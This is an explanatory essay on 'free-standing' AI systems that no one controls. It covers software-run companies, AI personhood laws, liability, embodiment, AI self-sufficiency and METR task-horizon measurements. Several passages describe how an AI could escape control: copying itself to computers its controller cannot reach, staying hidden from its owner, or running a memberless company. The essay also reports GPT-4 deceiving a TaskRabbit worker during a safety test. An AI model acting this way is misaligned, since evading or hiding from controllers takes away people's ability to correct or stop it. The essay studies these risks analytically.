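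Dependence on an AI system can also make switching it off harmful. If a hospital runs all its admissions through one system, patients might die if it were switched off, so the managers would put up with many smaller faults first. They are still its controllers, because they would switch it off if it began to do something worse. But if switching it off would do so much harm that no one would ever do it, the system has no controller in practice, even though it has an off switch.

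Finally, a system can escape by gaining the use of computers or accounts that its controller cannot reach, and continuing to run there after the controller has shut down the original. Escape differs from the other routes because the system's own actions cause it. A system pursuing almost any task might have a reason to escape, even without hating people or wanting freedom, because being stopped would prevent it from finishing.

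### Companies run by software

The law treats a program as property, so it cannot own anything or sign a contract. That prevents it from lawfully renting a server or hiring a technician on its own. A company can own property and sign contracts, and the law professor Shawn Bayern argues that American law already allows people to leave software in charge of one.

*Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (Bayern, 2019) summarises his argument, which concerns the limited liability company, or LLC. An LLC's owners, called members, run it under an operating agreement that can say almost anything, including that the company will do whatever a certain program decides. This alone does not put the program in charge, because the members can amend the agreement. But if every member leaves and the company survives, no one is left who can amend it.

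A company without members normally dissolves. Under the model statute on which more than twenty states base their LLC laws, this happens after 90 consecutive days without a member, and New York allows 180. Bayern reads both periods as defaults that an operating agreement can change. The New York statute permits 180 days "or such other period" as the agreement provides. An agreement could therefore let the company continue indefinitely without members.

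LoPucki considers this reading questionable, and the lawyer Matthew Scherer has argued that a company with no members can last only briefly under either statute. In another of Bayern's techniques, a founder sets up companies A and B with identical agreements that put a program in control, makes each company a member of the other, and withdraws from both. Each company then has exactly one member, so the rule about companies with none never applies.

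LoPucki tested part of the idea on an ordinary corporation, which usually has a board of human directors. He founded BA 230 Corporation in Delaware with a certificate stating that it would have no board and that BA 230 LLC would manage it instead. Delaware granted the charter. This is evidence that officials do not screen out such arrangements, but it doesn't show that a court would uphold one.

Bayern expects that challenges would be rare. In his example, a homeowner sells her house to a robot-run LLC. The LLC does not have to show her its operating agreement, so the question need not arise at the sale, and it would be strange if she could later recover the house and keep the money just because she disliked the buyer. Courts would also struggle to distinguish a company with no members from one with thousands of members who can act only unanimously and so never do. Bayern (2019) responds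 at greater length, in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, to the objection that judges would find some way to prevent this. As far as these sources show, no court has settled the question.

Even if Bayern is right, a company with no members can still have a controller. The owner of the computers that run the program can turn them off, a court can freeze the company's bank account, and a legislature can change the law. The company form matters more to the condition that a free-standing system needs no continued help, because a program with a company could lawfully earn money, rent servers and pay people to do what it cannot do itself. Bayern gives the example of a program that runs vending machines and pays people to install and stock them.

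LoPucki defines an algorithmic entity as a legal entity that a program controls without human participation. People may have written the program, provided that they can no longer modify it. He argues that such entities would greatly worsen the threat from AI, beginning with the advantages of a legal identity. A program that encrypts people's files could collect a ransom in Bitcoin without a company, but could not easily buy property with it or open a bank account. The program could use a false human identity, but that would be illegal and always at risk of discovery. A company would give it a legal identity of a kind that business people are used to dealing with.

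He then argues that removing the human makes the company more dangerous. Almost any person would refuse to do some things, but a program without sympathy might do them. Governments can threaten a person with prison, and friends can apply social pressure, but neither works on a program. A program can also copy itself into a new company far more easily than a person can recruit a trustworthy partner. At the time, Delaware would form a company within an hour for $1,000, and Arizona charged $50 for its ordinary service.

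To show how copying would help, LoPucki imagines ten jurisdictions that each have a 90 per cent chance of banning algorithmic entities. A program with a company in each would keep one on average, since 10 × 0.1 = 1. If the ten decisions were independent, the chance of keeping at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. But legislatures imitate each other. If all ten always made the same decision, the chance would be only 10 per cent, so copying protects a program less when governments act together.

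Bayern sees few disadvantages in allowing these companies, because with one willing person's help, a program can already do nearly everything they could. *Algorithms as Legal Entities* describes how little that person might matter. A program called VITAL once had a seat on a company's board, but many people considered it a gimmick because it only gave advice and humans made the real decisions. In an LLC bound to follow a program, the program would make the decisions and the human agents would only sign the papers. This supports Bayern's point that requiring a human name cannot prevent software from running a company. But it doesn't fully answer LoPucki, since a human figurehead can still lose their nerve, talk to the police or go to prison.

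Boing Boing's *What happens if you give an AI control over a corporation?* (2018) objects that corporations run by people already behave much as LoPucki fears AI-run ones would, and that governments seldom punish the people in charge. This weakens his comparison, but governments could start prosecuting executives more often, which they could not do if a corporation had none.

Programs may also be easier to deter than LoPucki claims. Arbel (2026) proposes the "A-corp", a company that AIs run and humans own, and expects it to respond to the threat of liability because it would need its money to achieve its goals. LoPucki himself allows that a threat might change an algorithmic entity's methods, though he says nobody can deter it from its goals. A court could identify an A-corp's human owner, but whether that owner is also a controller depends on whether they can overrule the AIs that run the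 company.

### Laws against AI personhood

Several American states have responded by denying AI legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights and duties in law. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* traces the laws to Idaho in 2022, followed by North Dakota and Utah. Supporters of the Idaho law were mostly worried about rights for animals and the natural environment, and AI was almost an afterthought. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that measures in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri contain the same list of 11 categories that cannot be persons, with definitions copied from Utah.

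Tennessee's more recent Senate Bill 837 passed the Senate by 26 votes to 6 and the House by 93 to 2 in April 2026. It excludes AI from the legal meanings of "human being", "life" and "natural person", according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). That page listed the bill as awaiting Governor Bill Lee's signature on 26 April, while AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) lists it among the bills he signed.

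Such a law does not obviously stop Bayern's technique, which does not need a court to recognise a program as a person. The company is the legal person, and the program only decides what the company does. A ban on the technique would have to restrict who or what may run a company. The Ohio General Assembly's *House Bill 469* goes further in that direction. According to Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems*, the bill would prevent AI systems from owning property, managing bank accounts or serving as company executives, and would make human owners or developers responsible for harm. Even that would bind only people and companies. Gervais points out that law works by influencing human minds, so it can deter someone from releasing a system but cannot command the system afterwards.

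### Who is responsible

If nobody could control what a system did, it may be unfair to blame anybody for it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this problem the responsibility gap. We usually blame people for what a machine does only if they could have foreseen and prevented it. When a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, its maker may be unable to do either, and its user may understand it even less.

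According to Gervais, people who program a machine to disable a power grid are plainly responsible, and programmers are generally responsible for their mistakes too. A gap in responsibility is likely when people give a machine a reasonable goal and it chooses a harmful way to achieve it. The machine's decision may then break the causal link that courts often require between a person's conduct and the harm. LoPucki worries that people would exploit this by telling a program to maximise profit and then giving up control. If the program committed a crime, prosecutors might be able to prove only that launching it had been reckless.

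In California, people who developed, modified or used an AI can no longer defend themselves by arguing that it caused the harm autonomously, as National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) explains. Random Lengths News' *Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Bills to Protect Children Online From AI* (2025) reports that the governor signed the bill making this change, Assembly Bill 316, on 13 October 2025. The law came into force on 1 January 2026. It doesn't help when there is nobody to sue, for example because the system's user is dead and its developer has dissolved.

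Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) proposes moving liability from users to developers as users lose control. Its model is British law on self-driving cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the car is not criminally liable for how the car drives itself, and a 2018 Act protects users from civil claims. An insurer compensates the victim promptly and can then recover the money from the manufacturer or software company.

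Interface sorts AI agents into five levels, from narrow tools that a user directs closely to agents that decide for themselves when and how to act across the open internet. Users would bear most of the liability at the lowest levels and developers at the highest. At level 5, courts might apply strict liability, under which a developer would have to pay for harm even after taking reasonable care. Developers would therefore have a reason to add approval steps and emergency overrides, which would make the agent easier to control.

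Interface acknowledges that if less control always meant less liability, users could protect themselves by choosing the least controllable agent available. It therefore wants users to remain responsible for deciding carefully whether to deploy an agent at all. The comparison with cars is imperfect because British regulators must authorise a self-driving vehicle before it goes on the road, and no similar approval exists for agents.

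By contrast, an older post from Stanford Law School recommends "iterative liability", under which the original developer becomes less responsible as a system rewrites or copies itself, because the system's behaviour becomes harder to foresee. Liability would move to a later developer, which could be another AI. But an AI with no property cannot pay compensation, and laws against AI personhood are meant to prevent AIs from owning property. Interface's approach is better for a free-standing system because it at least gives the developer a reason to keep the system controllable while that is still possible.

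### Three test cases

Three agents show how the four powers determine whether a system is free-standing. All three can plan well, and nobody is supervising them.

The owner of the first agent has died. The agent still answers customers' letters from a rented server, and his bank pays the rent automatically. His executor has not found the account, and the hosting company has noticed nothing unusual because the rent arrives on time. Nobody who could stop the agent knows of any reason to, so it has no controller for now. But it is not free-standing, because it depends on money its owner set aside and will stop when that money runs out, unless someone adds more. If it began to earn its own rent, it would be free-standing until the executor or the hosting company found out about it.

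The second agent belongs to a consultant who believes she deleted it months ago. It is still running on her office computer, sending offers to suppliers under an old company name. She keeps the computer on for other work, so nobody has to do anything to keep the agent running. She could shut it down in a minute if she knew about it. If nobody else knows about it either, the agent is free-standing, but only until somebody finds it. An agent able to keep itself hidden could remain free-standing for much longer.

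The owner of the third agent knows exactly what it is doing and cannot stop it. If he has lost his password but the hosting company can switch the agent off at his request, it is not free-standing. Nor is it free-standing if it ignores his order to stop but still accepts other instructions from him, because he can direct it. It is free-standing in the fullest sense if it runs on computers in many countries, pays for them itself, takes no instructions, and cannot be removed by any of the hosts and governments that have tried. Telling more people about it would then not give anyone control. Its owner would be much like Robert Morris on the night he released his worm, when he could explain the program but could not stop it.

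## Whether a body or the ability to move is required

The dead man's agent, the consultant's forgotten agent and the agent that no government can remove all run on ordinary computers, without limbs or wheels, and any of them could lack a controller. This suggests that a free-standing AI system does not need a body. There are three serious arguments against this, and one is right on an important point, since an AI system that has to outlast human help needs a great deal of physical work done.

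People who ask whether AI needs a body may mean any of four things: a body in the strict sense, with sensors and moving parts that belong to the system; the ability to travel; any means of affecting the physical world; or the ability of a program to move or copy itself between computers. A system can have some of these without the others. A welding arm bolted to a factory floor has a body but cannot travel. A program that controls a building's heating and door locks affects the physical world without going anywhere. The Morris worm had no moving parts but copied itself to computers across the United States overnight.

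For a system escaping its controller, the ability to copy itself is usually more useful than the ability to move. A robot that walks out of a laboratory is still in one place, where someone can find and disable it, whereas a program that has copied itself to a second computer survives if the first is destroyed. Researchers have begun to test whether AI models can copy themselves in this way.

### Robots and situated agents

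ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), the standard also known as ISO 8373, defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that performs locomotion, manipulation or positioning. ("Actuated" means moved by motors or similar devices.) A robot need not travel, since manipulation or positioning is enough. It does need some autonomy, so an arm that a person steers from a distance is only a "robotic device". A draft of the next edition, ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), keeps this definition.

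ISO 8373 defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks without human intervention, based on the robot's current state and what it senses. This is operational autonomy, so a robot that is autonomous under ISO 8373 can still count as only automated under ISO/IEC 22989.

Having a body is also a poor guide to how independently a machine acts. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Two Axes of Robot Classification* (2026) proposes describing robots along two independent axes, form and autonomy. Form is whether a robot can handle objects, move around, or both. Autonomy depends on who does the planning. In a non-autonomous robot, a person determines every motion, in advance or by remote control. A low-autonomy robot works out its own motions, such as how to steer around an obstacle, but people have specified the possible sequences of actions. A high-autonomy robot also plans the actions.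 If told to load the dishwasher, it decides which items to pick up and where to put them.

The same machine can move up or down this scale when its owner installs different software. The proposal is meant for legislators, who have tended to judge a robot's autonomy by its shape. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Nobody Knows What a Robot Is* (2026) cites a US Senate bill on humanoid robots that covers anything resembling "a human silhouette". It is unclear whether this includes a robot with two arms and a wheeled base, which can have the same security flaws as one with legs. Like the scales for cars and AI agents, the proposed scale does not show whether anyone can stop the robot.

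A free-standing system does have to be "situated", meaning that it exists in an environment it can sense and change. *A Taxonomy of Embodiment in the AI Era* (2024), by researchers at Umeå University, quotes Franklin and Graesser's definition, in which an autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it, and acts on it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda". Software can be situated because the environment can be virtual. A spam filter's environment, for example, is made up of emails, which it reads and moves.

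In the taxonomy, having a body is a matter of degree, and an agent has more of one the more of its environment it can sense and affect. A smart speaker connected to thermometers and heaters has more of a body than a plain chatbot, and even MS-DOS, the old operating system, has a little of one when it runs on a PC with a keyboard and screen. By this definition, every free-standing system has a body, but so does almost every other program, so the word is more useful in its strict sense.

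### Doing harm without moving parts

One argument for requiring a body is that a program only changes data, while something has to move to injure a person or break a machine. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) come close to this view in *Embodied AI*, a review of the risks from AI systems that act in the physical world. They accept that purely virtual systems can cause harm, but say these systems can't do so directly in the physical world.

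An AI system does not need a body of its own to cause harm. *A Taxonomy of Embodiment in the AI Era* points out that computers already control power grids and salary payments. A program that shut down a grid in midwinter could kill people hundreds of miles from the computer it ran on, and one that emptied people's bank accounts would harm them without moving anything.

An AI might not need a robot body to cause even the most extreme harm. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, worked with an engineer and a mathematician to study whether an AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change. His Scientific American article, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, lists four things the AI would have to do: adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of key physical systems such as chemical plants, persuade people to help while hiding what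 it was doing, and keep operating without human support. Having a body is not on the list, though the last requirement would be hard to meet without machines that can do physical work.

A system that seems to have no body can also act through people, using them as "extended arms". The Umeå researchers call this "embodiment by proxy". It doesn't require tricking anyone, and whole companies already adjust what they do to fit decisions made by software because their managers want them to.

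The best-known early case comes from safety tests of GPT-4 that OpenAI described in March 2023. The model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. The testers carried out some of the steps for it, so the test was stronger evidence that a model could deceive a person than that it could hire one without help.

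RentAHuman, a website where AI agents hire people for physical tasks, launched in February 2026. According to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*, people list their skills and location, and agents assign them tasks and pay in stablecoins, digital currencies designed to hold a steady value. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reports more than 11,000 job ads, including one offering $30 an hour to count pigeons in Washington. When beer ran low at a convention, an agent helping to run the event paid someone to deliver more.

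It is unclear how much real work the site produces. The Decoder thought it was probably a joke, and an Ars Technica reporter earned nothing on it (*I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman*, 2026).

Andon Labs, a safety startup that puts AI agents in charge of small businesses, offers better evidence. When the company's café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, screened applications, interviewed people by phone and made offers, according to Fortune (2026). At its San Francisco shop, the company gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna hired staff but made mistakes with their schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. It later dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written the shop's attendance policy, but The Next Web's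 *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that it needed a reminder to look the policy up.

Luna is not free-standing, because Andon Labs can overrule it or close the shop. The lab is also the workers' formal employer and guarantees their pay. A system with no controller would have to pay workers some other way, perhaps through a memberless company of the kind Bayern describes. Still, the shop shows that an agent can direct people's physical work for weeks at a time without owning any robotic hardware.

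People hired by an AI are less dependable than machinery it controls directly, because they can refuse an order, ask what it is for, or call the police. But a courier rarely asks why a customer wants a parcel, so these safeguards work best when a task looks suspicious by itself.

### Thinking without a body

A second argument is that real intelligence needs a body. It draws on the embodiment hypothesis, which holds that intelligence emerges from an agent's interaction with its environment. *A Taxonomy of Embodiment in the AI Era* collects some of the evidence from humans. Lakoff and Johnson argued that many metaphors grow out of bodily experience. Reading a word associated with light, such as "lamp", makes the pupils shrink. In the late 1980s, the roboticist Rodney Brooks applied similar ideas to machines, building robots that reacted directly to what they sensed instead of using a detailed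 internal model of the world.

On this view, a chatbot's knowledge of the world is second-hand. When the Umeå researchers asked ChatGPT how milk tastes straight after an orange, it replied that the milk tastes sour and curdled. ChatGPT has never drunk milk, so it was drawing on what people have written about their own experiences.

This evidence concerns how humans became intelligent, and machines might become intelligent in another way. Even if a language model depends on the writings of people who had bodies, it doesn't follow that the model itself needs one. The hypothesis, as the taxonomy quotes it, also refers only to "an environment", which could be a network of computers.

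A free-standing system only has to be able to plan across varied situations, which systems without bodies already do to some extent. Running a shop involves recruitment, stock, suppliers and customers, and nobody could write down every situation in advance. Luna handles this badly at times, but its known mistakes, such as failing to consult its own policy, are not obviously due to the lack of a body. In January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra wrote that agents still lagged behind people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory, even as they surpassed human experts at one-off tasks. Both weaknesses would make an agent a poor planner over months, but neither is a physical limitation.

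A body may still matter for understanding physical situations. Barez (2026) observes in *AI robots can go rogue* that tilting a kettle is the same movement whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand, and that the models now running robots struggle with this kind of judgement. This weakness would make a system clumsy or dangerous in a kitchen, but it wouldn't prevent the system from renting servers, writing software or hiding from its owner.

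### Running without people

The third argument is the strongest. AI systems need chips and power, and both depend on people to do the mining, construction, transport and repair. A post by AI Impacts, a research group, gives some details. People run the power plants that supply the grid. The graphics chips used for AI last about five to seven years, and making new ones involves one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Much of the know-how exists only in the minds of engineers, who learned it through apprenticeship and experience. A system that couldn't do physical work would therefore stop running soon after people stopped doing that work.

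Cotra uses this dependence to define a milestone she calls a "completely self-sufficient AI population", which could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Just to stay switched on, it would need robots to maintain the power supply and the buildings that house the chips. It could grow for a while by making its software more efficient. After that, it would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power sources. She writes that today's AI systems clearly can't do this.

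Some robots depend on people more than they appear to. Earlier in 2026, a humanoid robot ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human world record. But Barez notes that it followed a pre-mapped route in its own lane, with a human support crew behind it in case something broke.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers robotics, disagree about what limits humanoid robots. Cotra thinks it is mainly their software. She says companies already build thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids a year, and better software could make those bodies useful. Lee thinks the bodies are a serious problem too. The human hand is full of touch sensors and can apply just enough force to lift something without crushing it. A human body can also work for decades, whereas a prototype robot might need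 repairs after a few days.

Durability matters because robots that break down too often would spend all their time repairing each other and have none left for the power plants. A million robots that each run for five years before breaking down need about 200,000 major repairs a year. If each breaks down every week, they need 52 million.

Lee also doubts that nearly complete automation would be enough. Factories often find it cheaper to use a specialised machine for most of a job and a person for the rest, such as carrying parts to the machine. He expects this to continue, with machines doing 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs. The remaining work is scattered around the world, in mines, on telephone poles and in crawl spaces under buildings. If 100,000 sites each needed one hour of human work a day, 12,500 people working eight-hour days could cover them all in one place, but it would take 100,000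 people if the sites were too far apart to travel between.

So a self-sufficient population would need many durable robots across the whole supply chain that could handle surprises and repair one another. The robots would not have to look human. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if the machines they operated had bigger knobs.

The AI systems would also need engineers' unwritten knowledge. Lee suspects that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of this knowledge by then, because automating chip production is profitable, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error. Her reply is more convincing for chip factories than for the many obscure suppliers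 further up the supply chain, where automating each job is less profitable. She expects general-purpose robots to do that work.

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years and a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens. Their forecasts differ partly because Cotra thinks very advanced AI might design tiny self-replicating machines based on biology, which would avoid the need for ordinary robots, mines and chip factories. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks the technology could take decades to develop.

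This dependence, which people sometimes find reassuring, gives an AI with long-term goals a reason to keep people alive, but not a reason to obey them. AI Impacts argues that such an AI would destroy itself if it killed everyone before it could replace them. It could practise the necessary skills first, but people would notice an AI running its own chip factory much more easily than one lying about its intentions. Cotra considers it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and stay firmly in control while people still did key physical tasks for them.

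Cotra and Lee discuss a possible version of this in which workers would wear cameras and earpieces and an AI would tell them exactly what to do. Cotra suggests that a thousand workers might be enough, while Lee thinks it would take tens of millions. The number matters because an AI that needs only a few thousand people might manage with those it could coerce or recruit, though Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions.

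The argument shows that an AI system needs physical work done to outlast humanity, but a free-standing system only has to run without help that people give for its sake. A system hidden among thousands of rented servers uses the same electricity and replacement chips as everyone else's software.

In theory, people could stop such a system by cutting power to every computer it might be using, but they might never be willing to if that also shut down hospitals, banks and water systems.

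### What a body adds

Perlo and colleagues sort the risks of embodied AI into four groups. Many of these risks extend those of virtual AI, but a body often makes them worse.

- *Physical* risks include deliberate attacks and accidents. A household robot might leave a full glass on a sloping table, or a swarm of robots caught in a jam might run people over while trying to get free.
- *Informational* risks include spying and misinformation. A security camera watches one spot, but a robot can carry cameras and microphones from room to room.
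- *Economic* risks include the loss of manual jobs and the concentration of wealth among the owners of robots.
- *Social* risks include discrimination, unclear liability and unhealthy relationships with machines. If a robotic surgeon removed a healthy organ by mistake, it might be hard to decide whom to blame.

The clearest difference a body makes is in how quickly harm happens and whether anyone can undo it. A crushed hand can't be reversed the way a mistaken bank payment often can. Most of these physical risks exist even when a robot has a controller, since it can still drop something on a child while its owner is in the next room.

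A system without a body might also acquire one. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, describe the millions of robots already in use, counting driverless cars and drones, as possible arms and legs for AI. They warn that losing control of an AI agent would have worse consequences if it could act through such machines. The robots would not need to be intelligent, because the agent would do the planning.

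Robots that reproduce could be dangerous with very little intelligence. *Robot Evolution* (Eiben, Ellers and colleagues, 2021) discusses machines that evolve in the physical world. Each robot has a digital specification that serves as its DNA. A computer mixes the specifications of two successful robots, or randomly changes the specification of one, and an automated workshop builds the offspring. Engineers might use this to adapt robots to places people cannot easily reach, such as mines and nuclear power plants.

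Eiben and colleagues argue that such robots could do significant harm with only animal-level intelligence, much as locusts can strip a region of its crops without planning to cause a famine. The robots might multiply until they used up local resources. They might evolve harmful ways of doing their jobs, such as dismantling houses for the stone, because selection favours whatever works. They might also come to dominate people by being more capable, even if they meant well.

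The risk is still remote, because no 3D printer can make a complete working robot with its own processor, battery and sensors. Existing systems must combine printed parts with components that people supply, which gives those people a simple means of control. Eiben and colleagues also suggest allowing reproduction only in a central facility with a kill switch, though they warn that evolving robots might get around such measures.

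A swarm of this kind would probably not be free-standing even if nobody could stop it, because, like the Morris worm, it could not plan across varied situations.

### A server agent, a robot vacuum and a humanoid

The table compares an agent that runs on one server, an ordinary robot vacuum cleaner, and a humanoid robot whose planning takes place in a distant data centre.

| System | Own moving parts | Can travel | Ways to affect the physical world | Can copy itself |
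|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server agent | No | No | Connected machines, hired people | Only if it gains access to another computer |
| Robot vacuum | Yes | Yes, around the home | Its wheels and brushes | No |
| Cloud-run humanoid | Yes | Yes | Its limbs, and anything else the planner can reach | The planning software might, but the body cannot |

The vacuum cleaner has a body and moves by itself, yet it is the furthest of the three from being free-standing. It cannot plan beyond cleaning floors, and anyone in the house can pick it up. If it rolled out of the front door and nobody could find it, it would have no controller, but its battery would soon run out.

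The server agent cannot move, but like the dead man's agent, it could become free-standing if it earned enough to pay its own rent and stayed unnoticed. Staying on one server would make it vulnerable, because anyone who found the machine could switch it off.

A humanoid whose planning software runs in a data centre is two systems joined by a network. The Foundation for American Innovation explains that only the control of individual motions must run on board, because it cannot wait for a signal. Planning can tolerate a delay, so it could run in the cloud, although most high-autonomy robots now do both on board. If someone cut the connection, the humanoid might keep its balance but would receive no new plans. The planning software would keep running even if the humanoid were destroyed, and might take over another body. Whether the combined system is free-standing therefore depends on whether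 anyone can direct, correct or stop the software in the data centre.

A body can even make a system easier to control, since the body is visible, occupies one place at a time and needs charging. Requiring a body would also exclude the charity's book-preserving system from the definition, even though nobody can stop it, and would not help identify which robots are out of control. Embodiment is better treated as a separate fact that affects what kinds of harm a system can do directly and, if there are enough capable robots, how long it could last without people. The charity's system would stop when the power failed, whereas Cotra's self-sufficient population could repair the power station.

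## How close existing systems come

Researchers have evidence about real systems on each of the four conditions, but far more for some than for others. Hundreds of timed tasks measure what AI agents can plan and complete. Fewer tests examine whether agents can copy themselves or resist shutdown, and only a handful of well-documented incidents show what agents have done when nobody was watching closely.

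### How long a task an agent can complete

METR, a nonprofit, produces the best-known measure of how capable AI agents are, the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the length of tasks, measured by how long they take people, that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the first step is to pay skilled professionals to attempt each task. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person took an hour and another took four, the task counts as two hours long. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve relating its success rate to task length. One way of writing the curve is

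p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50 per cent horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. For p to be 80 per cent, (t/h)^b must be a quarter, so if b is 1, the agent's 80 per cent horizon is a quarter of its 50 per cent horizon.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from late 2025, had a 50 per cent horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, and METR put the true value between 1 hour 15 minutes and 5 hours 50 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours, but Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval for this estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model could solve some of METR's hardest tasks, so few tasks were left that could show the limit of its ability. In May, METR added Claude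 Mythos Preview at around 16 hours and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

METR added much longer tasks in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That figure is second-hand and has no uncertainty interval, so it is best treated as approximate. It would mean the horizon grows about tenfold each year. The original paper found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, which multiplies the horizon by a little over three each year.

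The trend in time horizons is more certain than the time horizon of any one model. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the figures while allowing for uncertainty in human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But an error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.

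Equal multiples on METR's time-horizon scale do not always represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

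### What the time horizon leaves out

METR explains that a 12-hour horizon describes how hard a task is for people, not how long an agent can run alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The horizon also doesn't mean that an agent will succeed in half of its attempts at any given task. On tasks that take people about 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

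The psychologist Gary Marcus objects that a 50 per cent success rate is a low standard. He argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that reliability has been the main problem with generative AI and that a graph of 50 per cent success cannot address it. METR replies that its 80 per cent horizons show a very similar trend. It does not publish a 99 per cent horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

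Reliability matters more for a free-standing system than for an office assistant, because nobody is there to repair its mistakes. Suppose a system has to complete 20 separate jobs a month to keep running, and has a 95 per cent chance of completing each. Its chance of completing all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. A system that can notice a failure and try again would do better.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, because they are self-contained and a computer can check the answers. The human testers had about as much background as a new employee, so an experienced employee would often finish sooner. Data from inside AI companies suggest that these factors make a large difference. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents were completing on their own 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent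 in March, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13 per cent. So the task length at which agents succeed half the time is probably a few hours at most for OpenAI's own research work, compared with about a week for METR's tasks.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to estimate the length of task that agents complete 80 per cent of the time. He gets about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. METR's chart puts Claude Mythos Preview at 4 hours for the same success rate. The comparison is imprecise because the companies' tasks and METR's differ in more than how tidy they are. But the gap is too wide to treat METR's horizons as the length of ordinary job an agent can handle.

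Success rates also vary greatly by type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35 per cent at launching them and 25 per cent at writing the code that serves models to users. Models are particularly weak at judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models in METR's November update had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

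Household administration is closer to what an agent would have to do to look after itself. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* describes ShellBench, a test that gives agents a simulated life full of emails, calendars, receipts and phishing attempts. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but across three identical runs it succeeded every time on fewer than half of the tasks. On a task about paying bills, the agents recommended duplicate or incorrect payments in 40.3 per cent of cases. An agent that made such mistakes with its own server rent could lose its server.

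Even so, the strongest agents plan well enough to meet the intelligence condition, which does not require any particular level of reliability. Their weaknesses matter more for how long they could last without anyone to correct them.

### How much people still supervise

Running unsupervised is the easiest condition to meet, because a person only has to stop watching. METR examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff described AI mainly as an assistant to researchers and seldom as a fully autonomous contributor, though they saw signs that this would soon change. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

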